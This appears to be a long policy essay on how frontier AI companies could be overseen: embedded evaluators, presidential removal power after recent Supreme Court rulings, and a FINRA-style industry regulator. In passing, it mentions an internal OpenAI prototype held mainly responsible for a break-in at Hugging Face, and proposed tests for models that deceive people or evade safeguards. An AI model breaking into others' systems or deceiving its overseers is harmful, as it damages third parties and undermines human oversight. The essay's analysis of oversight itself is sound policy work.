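Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the case for embedded oversight shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He thinks oversight should focus on the company, because many of the worst risks come from decisions it makes long before it has a product to test, such as how it sets up a training run and what it lets a model do internally. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release.

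Leicht wants the US government to back outside evaluators and secure their access to the companies. The evaluators would investigate incidents and keep a few people permanently inside each company to read logs, follow internal discussions and question executives. If they saw something alarming, they could go directly to an official with the power to intervene. They would have little authority of their own, and the government would have to decide separately on any further action.

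Leicht prefers outside organisations to government inspectors partly because the government has too few people with the right skills. Different departments are also competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built up in one might go to waste if another won. Safety researchers already trust groups such as METR, but he expects they would stop talking if officials joined their conversations. He also dislikes the idea of political officials working inside private companies, as they do in China, and sees outside evaluators as a layer of separation between the state and the companies.

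Leicht's plan would not need a new law at first. The White House would tell the companies what it wanted, and they would probably comply to protect their stock market listings and their relations with the administration. Leicht calls this objectionable and would prefer legislation, but he doubts that Congress will act in time.

The plan would have been useful in June, when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline after a trusted partner reported a flaw. Evaluators already inside Anthropic could have told officials how serious the flaw was. But the evaluators would have had no say in the decision, so officials could still have acted on weak evidence.

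### Dismissal, capture and the missing halt power

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. The removal model used earlier also applies when she decides whether to publish a damaging finding, except that she risks losing access instead of her post.

METR's own statements show this pressure. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR had also tried not to invite comparisons between companies in an earlier assessment of several of them, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a reader's comment on that report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could silently leave the process at any time. None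 of this shows that METR hid a danger, and it deserves credit for being open about the pressure. But an evaluator with guaranteed access would not have had to consider whether its reports might discourage companies from cooperating.

Financial ties add more pressure on some evaluators than on others. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In their open letter, the evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind.

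Employees who talk to evaluators take risks too. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, other employees might conclude that saying nothing is safer. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

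A small team of evaluators can do only so much, even if they are fearless. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has roughly 880 employees for each METR evaluator. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

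Rotating examiners is a common remedy for capture, since it gives them less time to become loyal to the institutions they examine. Rotation would be hard to apply here because few organisations can do the work. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave even fewer evaluators available to each company. OpenAI's short engagements leave less time for loyalty to develop, but evaluators may have to leave just as they learn where to look.

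A law guaranteeing evaluators access would do more to protect them from dismissal. Leicht thinks that capture is a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could become more adversarial once the government required their presence. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested compulsory investigations of serious AI incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates American plane crashes and publishes its conclusions but cannot ground aircraft, so a similar body for AI could expose a dangerous practice but not stop it.

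Stopping it would require someone else to act on the evaluators' reports. In an essay published in June, Amodei had called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Embedded evaluators could give such an agency evidence but could not replace it. They could also report to the companies' existing internal overseers. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but both rely heavily on management for information. Either company could agree to let its evaluators report directly to these bodies without waiting for a law.

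### The six answers

The last column describes the inspectors of American banks and nuclear plants, on whom the idea is modelled.

| Question | Embedded evaluators, December 2026 | Bank and nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The developer | A government agency |
| Who can remove them? | Presumably the developer, by ending or not renewing the arrangement | The agency, but not the company |
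| Who pays them? | METR relies on donors; Anthropic pays Faculty directly | The agency, often from compulsory fees on the industry |
| What can they see? | At Anthropic, METR sees roughly what the company's risk teams see; at OpenAI, what each agreement allows | Whatever they need for their work, by law |
| Can they halt work? | No | The agency can order it; an inspector usually cannot do so alone |
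| Who can overrule them? | Management can ignore their advice and require some redactions | The agency's leaders and the courts; the legislature can change the law |

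## Federal oversight run by the president

Congress could give a federal agency the power to order a halt to a training run or a release, which embedded evaluators lack. But on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss at will the heads of agencies with this kind of power. Congress can still give an AI overseer either such power or independence from the president, but it will struggle to give it both.

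### The law of removal before 2026

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but, apart from impeachment, has no rule on dismissing them. The First Congress debated this gap in 1789, when it created the first government departments. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts the debate in his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). James Madison argued that dismissal was part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president, so Congress could not limit it. He wanted a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the public. This is consistent with his wish in *The Federalist 51* for each branch to have a will of its own, because he was writing there about separating the branches from one another, not dividing the executive.

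The Court first ruled fully on the question in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster, and President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Myers sued for his unpaid salary and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to remove people for whom he can no longer be responsible.

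Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, two years into his seven-year term. The law allowed his dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his lost pay and won unanimously. The Court held that the FTC's work was not executive, because the commission acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of a broad law, and partly like a court. The justices also relied on the reasoning behind the removal model used earlier, that an official who serves at someone else's pleasure cannot be expected to stay independent of that person.

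*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) went further than *Humphrey's Executor* in protecting officials from removal but weakened its reasoning. By 7 to 1, the Court upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes by senior government officials. The justices asked whether the protection stopped the president from doing his own job, rather than whether the prosecutor's work was executive. They also conceded in a footnote that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive to some degree.

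In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president fire the bureau's single director only for cause. The Court extended the ruling to a second single-headed agency a year later, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The 2020 decision left two exceptions to the president's power to fire officials, for expert commissions with several members and for some lower-ranking officers. Roberts and two other justices also suggested that Congress could solve the bureau's problem by giving it several members, so anyone designing an AI regulator after *Seila Law* had good reason to choose a commission.

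### The end of the commission exception

In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. The lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission and law. The Supreme Court then overruled that case by 6 to 3.

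Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He reasoned that officials who use that power are the president's deputies, and that they can answer to him only if he can dismiss them. The public can then hold the president responsible for what they do. Roberts added that placing an agency beyond the president's control does not free it from politics, since it often becomes more dependent on Congress. He cited a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters.

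The majority considered the FTC executive because it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in internal proceedings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. A capable AI regulator would probably need all three powers. Setting a danger threshold for every developer would be rule-making, ordering one developer to withhold a model would be deciding a case, and seeking a fine would usually mean going to court. The majority also gave a broader test, under which an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

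Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution's silence leaves the matter to Congress and the president. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She also thought Madison's views were less clear than the majority claimed. In 1789 he said there might be "strong reasons" why the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose work resembled a judge's, should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts answered that Madison had actually proposed a fixed term that the president could cut short. He also pointed out that 50 years of use had not stopped the Court from striking down Congress's veto over agency decisions in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

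Sotomayor's practical objection matters more for AI. She argued that a commission's other safeguards lose their force once the president can dismiss its members. A rule that no party may hold more than three of five seats means little if he can remove everyone from the other party, as he did at the FTC. Long terms cannot preserve expertise if he can end them early. She lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that the ruling is likely to place under presidential control. Its resident inspectors are a model for the evaluators now working inside AI companies.

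The ruling may also apply to staff below an agency's leaders. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. The majority did not decide whether it does. If courts read the ruling as Metzger fears, a president could dismiss the scientists who tested a model as well as the official who acted on their results.

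### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Her term runs to 2038.

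The vote was 5 to 4. The law lets the president remove a governor only "for cause", and the government argued that courts could not review his judgment of what counted as cause. The majority disagreed and held that the cause must suggest that a governor is unfit for the post, and not be an excuse to find a more agreeable replacement. A governor is also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump had announced the dismissal without giving Cook any of these.

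Roberts worried about the effect on governors who had not been dismissed. He wrote that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext for dismissal, governors would know it, and this would influence their votes.

He defended the exception on historical grounds. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and left its management to directors who answered to private stockholders. Congress chartered a second bank on similar terms in 1816. The founders had seen what happened when governments printed money to meet their immediate needs, and the majority views the Federal Reserve as a continuation of their solution.

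Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought the Constitution let the president dismiss Cook at will. Other dissenters objected that the Court did not need to settle so much at this early stage, so fewer justices support the exception than the general rule. Sotomayor, who opposed the general rule, had also criticised the exception in the FTC case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the majority did not explain why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, or how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep its protection.

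### Three options for an American AI overseer

None of the removal rules in the semi-presidential designs can be applied to a federal agency that can halt a release. Congress cannot dismiss the agency's head except by impeachment, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars it from keeping that power over officials who carry out the law. Nor can Congress give the head a term that nobody can cut short. Impeachment aside, only the president can dismiss the overseer. This avoids a contest in which two authorities keep dismissing each other's appointees, but it leaves the overseer answerable to a president who may want a particular decision.

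The simplest course is to accept presidential control and create an agency whose heads the president can fire at will. The agency could write binding standards, demand records and stop releases. Congress might still require cause for firing them, hoping that a later Supreme Court would uphold the protection. If the Court struck it down, the agency would probably keep its powers but answer to the president, because the Court has usually left the rest of an agency in place in such cases. The law could end the agency's power to stop releases if its heads lost their protection, but that would leave the country without any such power.

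A second option is to copy the Federal Reserve by creating a self-funding AI board with 14-year terms. The best argument for this is that a president facing an election may want an impressive model on sale even if its dangers appear later, just as he may want low interest rates even if inflation follows. But the majority in *Cook* relied on the history of American central banking, which goes back to the 1790s, and AI regulation has no comparable history. Congress could instead give the job to the Federal Reserve itself, but the exception covers the bank only so far as it follows the early banks' tradition. Licensing AI models would take it well outside that tradition and could endanger its existing protection.

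The third option is a body without executive power. The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished powers of an "investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. A board that tested models with the developers' consent and published the results would probably be safe. A board that could force developers to hand over models is a harder case, because it would be carrying out Congress's instructions against private companies. Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, so she evidently did not expect investigators to be safe.

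| Question | Agency with at-will heads | Board modelled on the Federal Reserve | Advisory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent | Whoever the law names |
| Who can remove it? | The president, for any reason | The president, only for cause, if courts accept the comparison | Whoever the law names, if the body has no executive power |
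| Who pays it? | Congress, or fees that Congress allows | Its own income | Congress |
| What can it see? | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it demand | What developers agree to share; compulsory access might cost it its protection |
| Can it halt work? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can overrule it? | The president, the courts, or Congress by passing a law | The courts, or Congress by passing a law | Developers and officials can ignore its advice |

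Congress can also make dismissals less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service points to rules that require a minimum number of members for an agency to act, or the support of a member of the minority party. Suppose an AI commission has five members, with at most three from one party, and a developer needs four votes to release a model. A president who wants a release can dismiss the two members who oppose it, but the three who remain cannot approve it until the Senate confirms a replacement.

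This works only if developers cannot release a model without approval. If they could release models whenever the commission failed to act, the dismissals would give the president what he wanted. The rule also would not stop a president who wanted to block every release, because he could dismiss two members and wait. The research service warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting at all, which would be a serious fault in an agency that had to respond to an AI system breaking into other organisations' computers.

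### Two disputes between an agency and the president

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency with a single administrator whom the president can fire at will. She can block a model's release if her staff's tests show a serious danger.

**The agency wants to block a release that the president wants.** The agency's testers find that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The president wants it on sale before a foreign rival's model. When the agency's administrator refuses to approve it, the president replaces her, as the head of government could in the earlier example, with an acting administrator who approves it.

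American law still requires an agency to give reasons for a decision, and a court can set aside a decision that ignores the evidence in the agency's own files, but only if someone sues. The developer has no reason to sue, and federal courts generally hear only people who can show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the harm is a disaster that has not happened. The Senate can refuse to confirm a permanent successor, and Congress can hold hearings, but neither step takes the model off sale. The most useful protection would be a rule requiring the agency to publish its testers' findings before anyone can approve the model, so that the president could overrule a warning only after it had been made public.

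**The president wants a block that the agency thinks baseless.** The tests show nothing alarming, but the president has quarrelled with the developer's chief executive and wants the model kept off the market. When the agency's administrator refuses to block it, he dismisses her, and her successor announces a danger that the staff never found. The courts are a stronger check in this case because the developer is losing money, has good lawyers and can point to the agency's own test results.

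Even so, a lawsuit takes time, and the president might not need the agency. The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take. The law behind export controls also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. A president who wanted to block a model on weak evidence would probably prefer this older power to a new agency that had to justify its decisions. Unless Congress narrowed that power, presidents could use it to bypass even careful procedures at an AI agency.

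The removal model shows how the same official could get both cases wrong without anyone dismissing her. The symbols *q*, *B*, *C* and *L* mean what they did before: the chance of danger, the value of blocking a dangerous model, the cost of blocking a safe one and the cost of losing her post. Let *p* be the chance of dismissal if she blocks the model and *s* the chance if she allows it. She blocks if

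*q* > (*C* + (*p* − *s*) × *L*) / (*B* + *C*).

The earlier values were 100 for *B*, 10 for *C* and 50 for *L*. If the president wants the release, *p* might be 0.6 and *s* zero, which gives the same 36% threshold as before. If he wants the block, *p* is zero and *s* is 0.6. The threshold is then below zero, so she blocks even a model she is certain is safe. In this example, she would do so whenever refusing to block it carried more than a 20% risk of dismissal, which is *C* divided by *L*. The 9% threshold she would choose if her job were secure applies only when the president does not care about the outcome.

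### What the administration built in 2026

The Trump administration has not set up an agency like this. It has relied on export law, requests and promises, and of these only the export law compelled a developer to withdraw a model.

On 2 June the president signed an executive order on early government access to new AI models. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind a private company only if the Constitution or an existing law gives the president that authority. Access under the order therefore depends largely on developers' cooperation. The administration also has a voluntary framework for developers but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check what companies have agreed to show the government or what officials do with the results.

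Requests can be effective without legal force, as with OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June. A company that has just watched the Commerce Department take a rival's models offline has good reason to take a request seriously. The threat works best if companies don't know the limits of the government's legal power, which is one reason to worry that neither the framework nor the export-control directive was public.

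The government's technical expertise on frontier models is largely in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards standards, national security and American competitiveness. Neither change needed a vote in Congress, and a later administration could reverse both just as easily. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block their release. The commerce secretary oversees both CAISI and the officials who run export controls, who can act on its test results. That could make the response to a real danger faster, but it gives the testers no protection from a secretary who wants a particular result.

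The companies promised more in the White House Accord of 29 September, namely internal controls and outside audits, but the accord still cannot compel them. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The FTC might also sue it for deceiving consumers with a false public promise, but the president can now dismiss the FTC's members if he disagrees with their choice of targets.

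On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and, according to Khaleej Times, has no background in the technology industry. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the Force is a coordinating body, not a conventional regulator, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force cannot itself sue an AI developer, but one of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which can.

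The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. That review could be useful after the summer's break-ins. But the Force's first task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials given that task have a reason to doubt any warning that would slow down an American developer.

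| Measure | What it could compel | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Action by federal officials; little from companies without other legal authority | Early access still relies on cooperation |
| Export-control directive of 12 June | Suspension of access to a model, with fines and prosecution behind it | Lifted on 30 June, but the power it relied on remains |
| Voluntary framework | Nothing directly | Unpublished |
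| CAISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Part of the Commerce Department, with a new name and emphasis since 2025 |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | OpenAI cited it in November when it took in outside evaluators |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing itself; some members lead agencies that can act | Report due around the start of February 2027 |

### Two blueprints for a stronger system

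OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation have each published a blueprint for federal oversight. OpenAI would have CAISI review frontier models but would not let it block a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes binding standards, with government examiners to check that developers meet them.

OpenAI's version would give the government evidence it now gets by request but leave the final decision with the developer. In the pathogen case above, the developer could release the model even if CAISI found the danger. The review would matter only if it changed someone else's behavior. A published warning might frighten customers and insurers, and could count against the developer in court after an accident. A confidential warning would leave the president to decide whether to use export controls. This design also benefits OpenAI, which could truthfully say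 that the government had reviewed its models, even though the government would have no veto over them.

The other blueprint would divide control much more. Binding standards would stop a developer from writing the rule and then judging itself by it. Examiners would also have the legal right of access that METR and the other embedded evaluators lack. But under the Court's reasoning, writing and enforcing standards are executive powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss whoever led the work. He could weaken the standards through a new appointee, or have examiners concentrate on companies he disliked.

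The weaker blueprint leaves more room for legal independence because a reviewer that cannot block anything uses little or no executive power. Congress might be able to protect the reviewer's head from dismissal if it moved the reviewer out of the Commerce Department, where CAISI's director answers to a secretary whom the president can fire at will.

Congress could combine the two. A protected body would test models and publish its findings, and a separate agency under the president would decide whether to block a model. The agency would have to respond publicly to each warning within a fixed time, and models would stay off the market until it did. The president would keep the decision that the Constitution, on the Court's reading, gives him, but he could not stop the publication of the testers' findings, the part of the process a president under pressure would most want to control. The main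 difficulty is access to the models. A protected body that could demand them from companies might have too much executive power to keep its protection. The agency could demand the models and pass them on, but the testers would then rely on a president's appointee for their evidence.

### Should a president have the last word?

The main argument for presidential control is that voters can identify the person responsible. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If an independent commission approved a model that then caused a disaster, voters could not remove its members, and the president could truthfully say the decision was not his. Halting a frontier model also affects defence, foreign policy and a large part of the economy. It's reasonable to want an elected official to weigh these together, particularly when a model may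 be doing harm and a commission would need days to assemble a majority. At-will dismissal also lets a president quickly replace a captured overseer.

This argument is strongest for an emergency halt. It is weaker for routine judgments about test results, which are technical and gain little from a president's preferences. An election is also a poor way to correct a single decision. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues, and a second-term president cannot run again, so if he approved a dangerous model, voters could punish only his party.

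Favouritism is the more immediate danger. A few companies want permission to sell valuable products, and a president who can grant or refuse it can ask for something in return. Sotomayor warned that agencies without protection could be used to reward allies and punish opponents. The models could also help a president control the government, which gives him another reason to want influence over the companies that make them.

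Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the president must control the FTC, but in a separate opinion he asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them. As the Congressional Research Service notes, he thought Congress might need enough votes to override a veto to take any of that power back. Legislators considering an AI agency can take presidential control into account before deciding how much power to give it. If they distrust the president, or expect to distrust the next one, they may give the agency too little power to stop a dangerous model.

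The case for presidential control also depends on the public knowing what the president's officials did. After the unpublished export-control directive of June 2026, voters knew to hold the president responsible but had little evidence for judging whether he was right.

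## An industry-funded regulator on the FINRA model

A federal AI regulator with legal force would answer to the president, but the people who write its standards and test AI models need not be federal employees. They could work for a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. The usual template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

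### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but brokerages have little choice about joining it. Federal law requires nearly all brokerages that deal with the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one available to most of them. It has roughly 3,200 member firms, and a firm it expels loses most of its business.

Members pay FINRA fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. A critical essay, Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, puts FINRA's 2024 operating revenue at $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from members. Congress does not vote on this money each year, so it cannot punish FINRA by cutting its budget.

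FINRA writes its own rules but must file every change with the SEC. The SEC must approve most changes before they take effect, and this can take up to 240 days after it publishes the proposal for comment. The SEC can add or delete FINRA rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's staff inspect firms, demand records and bring charges. A panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides each case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC automatically pauses most penalties, but not an expulsion.

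Public governors, who have no significant ties to the industry, must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven governors, and the board fills most of the other seats. Neither the president nor the SEC appoints any governors. The SEC can remove a governor only after a hearing and for serious faults, such as wilfully breaking the law or failing, without good reason, to enforce the rules.

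### Hassabis's standards body and the Bessent plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, though Hassabis does not say who would choose them. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" and would pay for skilled staff and computing power for large-scale testing.

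The body would define frontier models as those scoring above a threshold on a set of benchmarks, which it would keep updating. The rules could cover any model above the threshold, American or foreign, open or closed, and would exempt the rest. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

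Developers would help design the early tests. Eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

This plan would do little about training and internal use. A review before release would not have covered the internal prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A coordinated slowdown could cover earlier stages of development, but Hassabis does not explain who would order one or whether a developer could refuse.

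Days later, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Hassabis had called for federal oversight without choosing an agency. The plan would also give Wall Street a larger role, alongside the AI companies, in setting safety standards. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bloomberg's sources did not say who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how closely the SEC would supervise it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, which President Trump had not yet seen.

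### From a federal plan to a private one

The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. FINRA's compulsory membership rests on an act of Congress, so an executive order could not have copied it without support from an existing law.

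Hindustan Times reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had told Trump their concerns about an industry-funded regulator and stalled the plan. Musk's involvement is surprising because Eastland and Cook had listed him in July among those who praised Hassabis's recommendations.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described their plan to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. No public report shows that it had started work by early December.

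Their plan copies FINRA's industry funding but not its supervision by the SEC, so a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The plan also exposes its members to competition law, since rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's actions in the case. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from a competition-law challenge because the SEC supervised them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

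The government, meanwhile, has pursued the voluntary White House Accord, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards a self-regulation standard. On 3 December, companies that had signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A developer that hires its own auditor has more control over the process than a brokerage, which cannot choose who inspects it for FINRA.

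Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He says he will spend more time on policy.

### Who pays the examiner

Tech Trenches objects that developers would fund the body with the power to delay them and would help write its first tests. The essay also doubts FINRA's record. Andrew Tuch, who teaches law at Washington University, reviewed FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them punished for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Good behavior is unlikely to explain the absence of such cases, because those years included the aftermath of a financial crisis, but the SEC may have dealt with the worst offenders itself.

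Industry funding would probably do more harm in AI because so few companies would share the cost. FINRA's regulatory fees average about $300,000 per member firm, and although the largest firms pay far more, most firms could not damage FINRA by withholding their share. Suppose instead that five developers split a $500 million budget equally. A developer that left during the voluntary stage would take $100 million, a fifth of the budget, with it. Compulsory fees under a fixed formula would remove that threat, though developers could still lobby over the formula.

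Delaying one developer's release also greatly benefits its competitors. If major models come out about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimated in their paper on internal audit, a 30-day review takes up more than a quarter of that time. Each developer would therefore want its own review to end early and its rivals' reviews to run long.

The body might therefore be too lenient with its main funders and too strict with everyone else. Tech Trenches points out that compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies, and that the threshold for a frontier model will cover more of them as training becomes cheaper, unless the body keeps raising it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, roughly triples each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could reach the same score with about 4% of the computing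 power. The large developers would have little reason to press for a higher threshold.

The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the leading American AI developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Bessent shares some of this concern. He testified to a House committee that large AI companies must not be allowed "regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

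The article from the Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, a practice that damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. It argues that a majority of public governors may not be enough protection, because their interests can change over time. It instead proposes separating three jobs and their budgets: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies would fund tools that every evaluator could use, but would pay nothing towards the definitions. Developers would therefore pay for the work that involves the least judgment about their own models, but someone else would have to pay for the definitions. If Congress did, the regulator would lose some of the freedom from annual budgets that FINRA has.

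Some problems would remain no matter who funded the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of the regulator's findings might be matters of national security. Allied governments may not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes its system.

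### Expertise, speed and predictability

Defenders of industry funding point out that few people can test a frontier model, and most of them work for the developers. A private body can pay them more than federal salary scales usually allow. Tech Trenches replies that the government could hire the same engineers with public money. It could, but Congress would have to approve the salaries and the budget, and keep approving the budget in later years. This practical argument for industry money does not depend on trusting the industry's motives.

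A private body can hire people and buy computing power quickly, but the need for SEC approval weakens speed as an argument for this model. If every new test counted as a rule change, the SEC could take up to 240 days to approve it, and at least two of Hassabis's quarterly updates would fall due in that time. The SEC could instead approve the general method once and leave individual tests to the body, but that would give private testers more power with less supervision.

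Developers would gain most from predictability. Eastland and Cook reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI considered the government's interventions in June excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. A published test with a deadline would let a company plan a release and challenge a refusal. The public would benefit too, because a president would find it harder to favour one company under a fixed test than under the unexplained standard used to take Anthropic's models offline. But the president could still use export-control powers to remove a model that passed the test from the market.

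### The constitutional objection

Even a well-designed version might be unconstitutional. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA violates the US Constitution. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Under the Appointments Clause, the president must appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint lower-ranking ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's officials write rules and enforce federal securities law but were not appointed in either of these ways.

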